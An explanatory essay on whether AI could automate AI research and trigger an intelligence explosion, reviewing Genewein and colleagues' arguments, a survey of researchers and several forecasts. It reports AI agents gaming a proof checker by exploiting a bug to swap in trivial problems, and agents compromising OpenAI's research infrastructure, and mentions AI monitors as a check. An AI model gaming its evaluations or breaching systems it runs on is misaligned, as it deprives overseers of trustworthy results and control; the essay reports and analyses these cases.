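Genewein and colleagues give a calculation that favours acceleration despite the growing difficulty of research. They estimate that *effective compute*, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, after little more than a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost, matching the chip industry's 18-fold increase in research effort. They admit that this is slightly too generous, because growth in effective compute comes partly from extra spending. The calculation also covers only the thinking part of research, so experiments could still be the bottleneck.

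To explain the trouble with abstraction, they imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. That seems right, but a person who had read only those texts would be very unlikely to manage it either. People got from Newton to Einstein through more than two centuries of observation and argument. The example is better evidence that new physics needs experiments than that machines cannot form new ideas. If new physics does need experiments, their speed would limit how fast a machine could improve in physics. The limit may be weaker for algorithms, which a machine can test on a computer.

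The evaluation problem already occurs in practice. In one study, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly. Some other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI monitors could help if they were able to alert people or punish cheats, and if they could resist persuasion by other agents.

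OpenAI deliberately slowed some of its research in the summer of 2026. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the next week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Restrictions on one kind of model can therefore slow work on that kind much more than they slow research as a whole.

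Genewein and colleagues don't call any of the seven decisive. They think it is hard to tell whether each one would halt progress for years or only slow it down, and they leave this open for further research. They write that self-improvement might fizzle out quickly, explode, or do something in between. They do expect friction to stop any growth toward infinity long before it gets there, producing an S-shaped curve. This casts doubt on the strongest of the five claims but leaves acceleration open, and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

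### What researchers expect

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers generally accepted that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Those at universities were more skeptical about explosive growth than those at companies.

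A sample of 25 is too small to represent the whole field, and the interviews took place before most of the progress described here. Someone can also consider an event a severe risk without expecting it to happen. The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret, since people at the companies see more of the evidence but may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress. Still, these leading researchers generally disagreed about the speed of self-improvement rather than about whether it broke some law.

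Forecasts since then still differ widely. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model that predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032. Pachocki thinks that as early as 2027, AI could contribute to a burst of discoveries in how to train AI.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that machines can reach expert level at difficult intellectual work, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because proof checkers can verify mathematics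 and no comparable tool yet exists for research ideas.

In a debate hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. Patel is predicting when machines will match the best people, which could happen through steady progress, without an explosion. Erdil's 20% is the chance of one particular cause, an explosion, within a little over two years, and full automation may include physical work that needs robots as well as intelligence. Giving an explosion a 20% chance by 2029 also means that Erdil does not consider it comparable to perpetual motion, because no physicist would give a perpetual motion machine a 20% chance of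 working.
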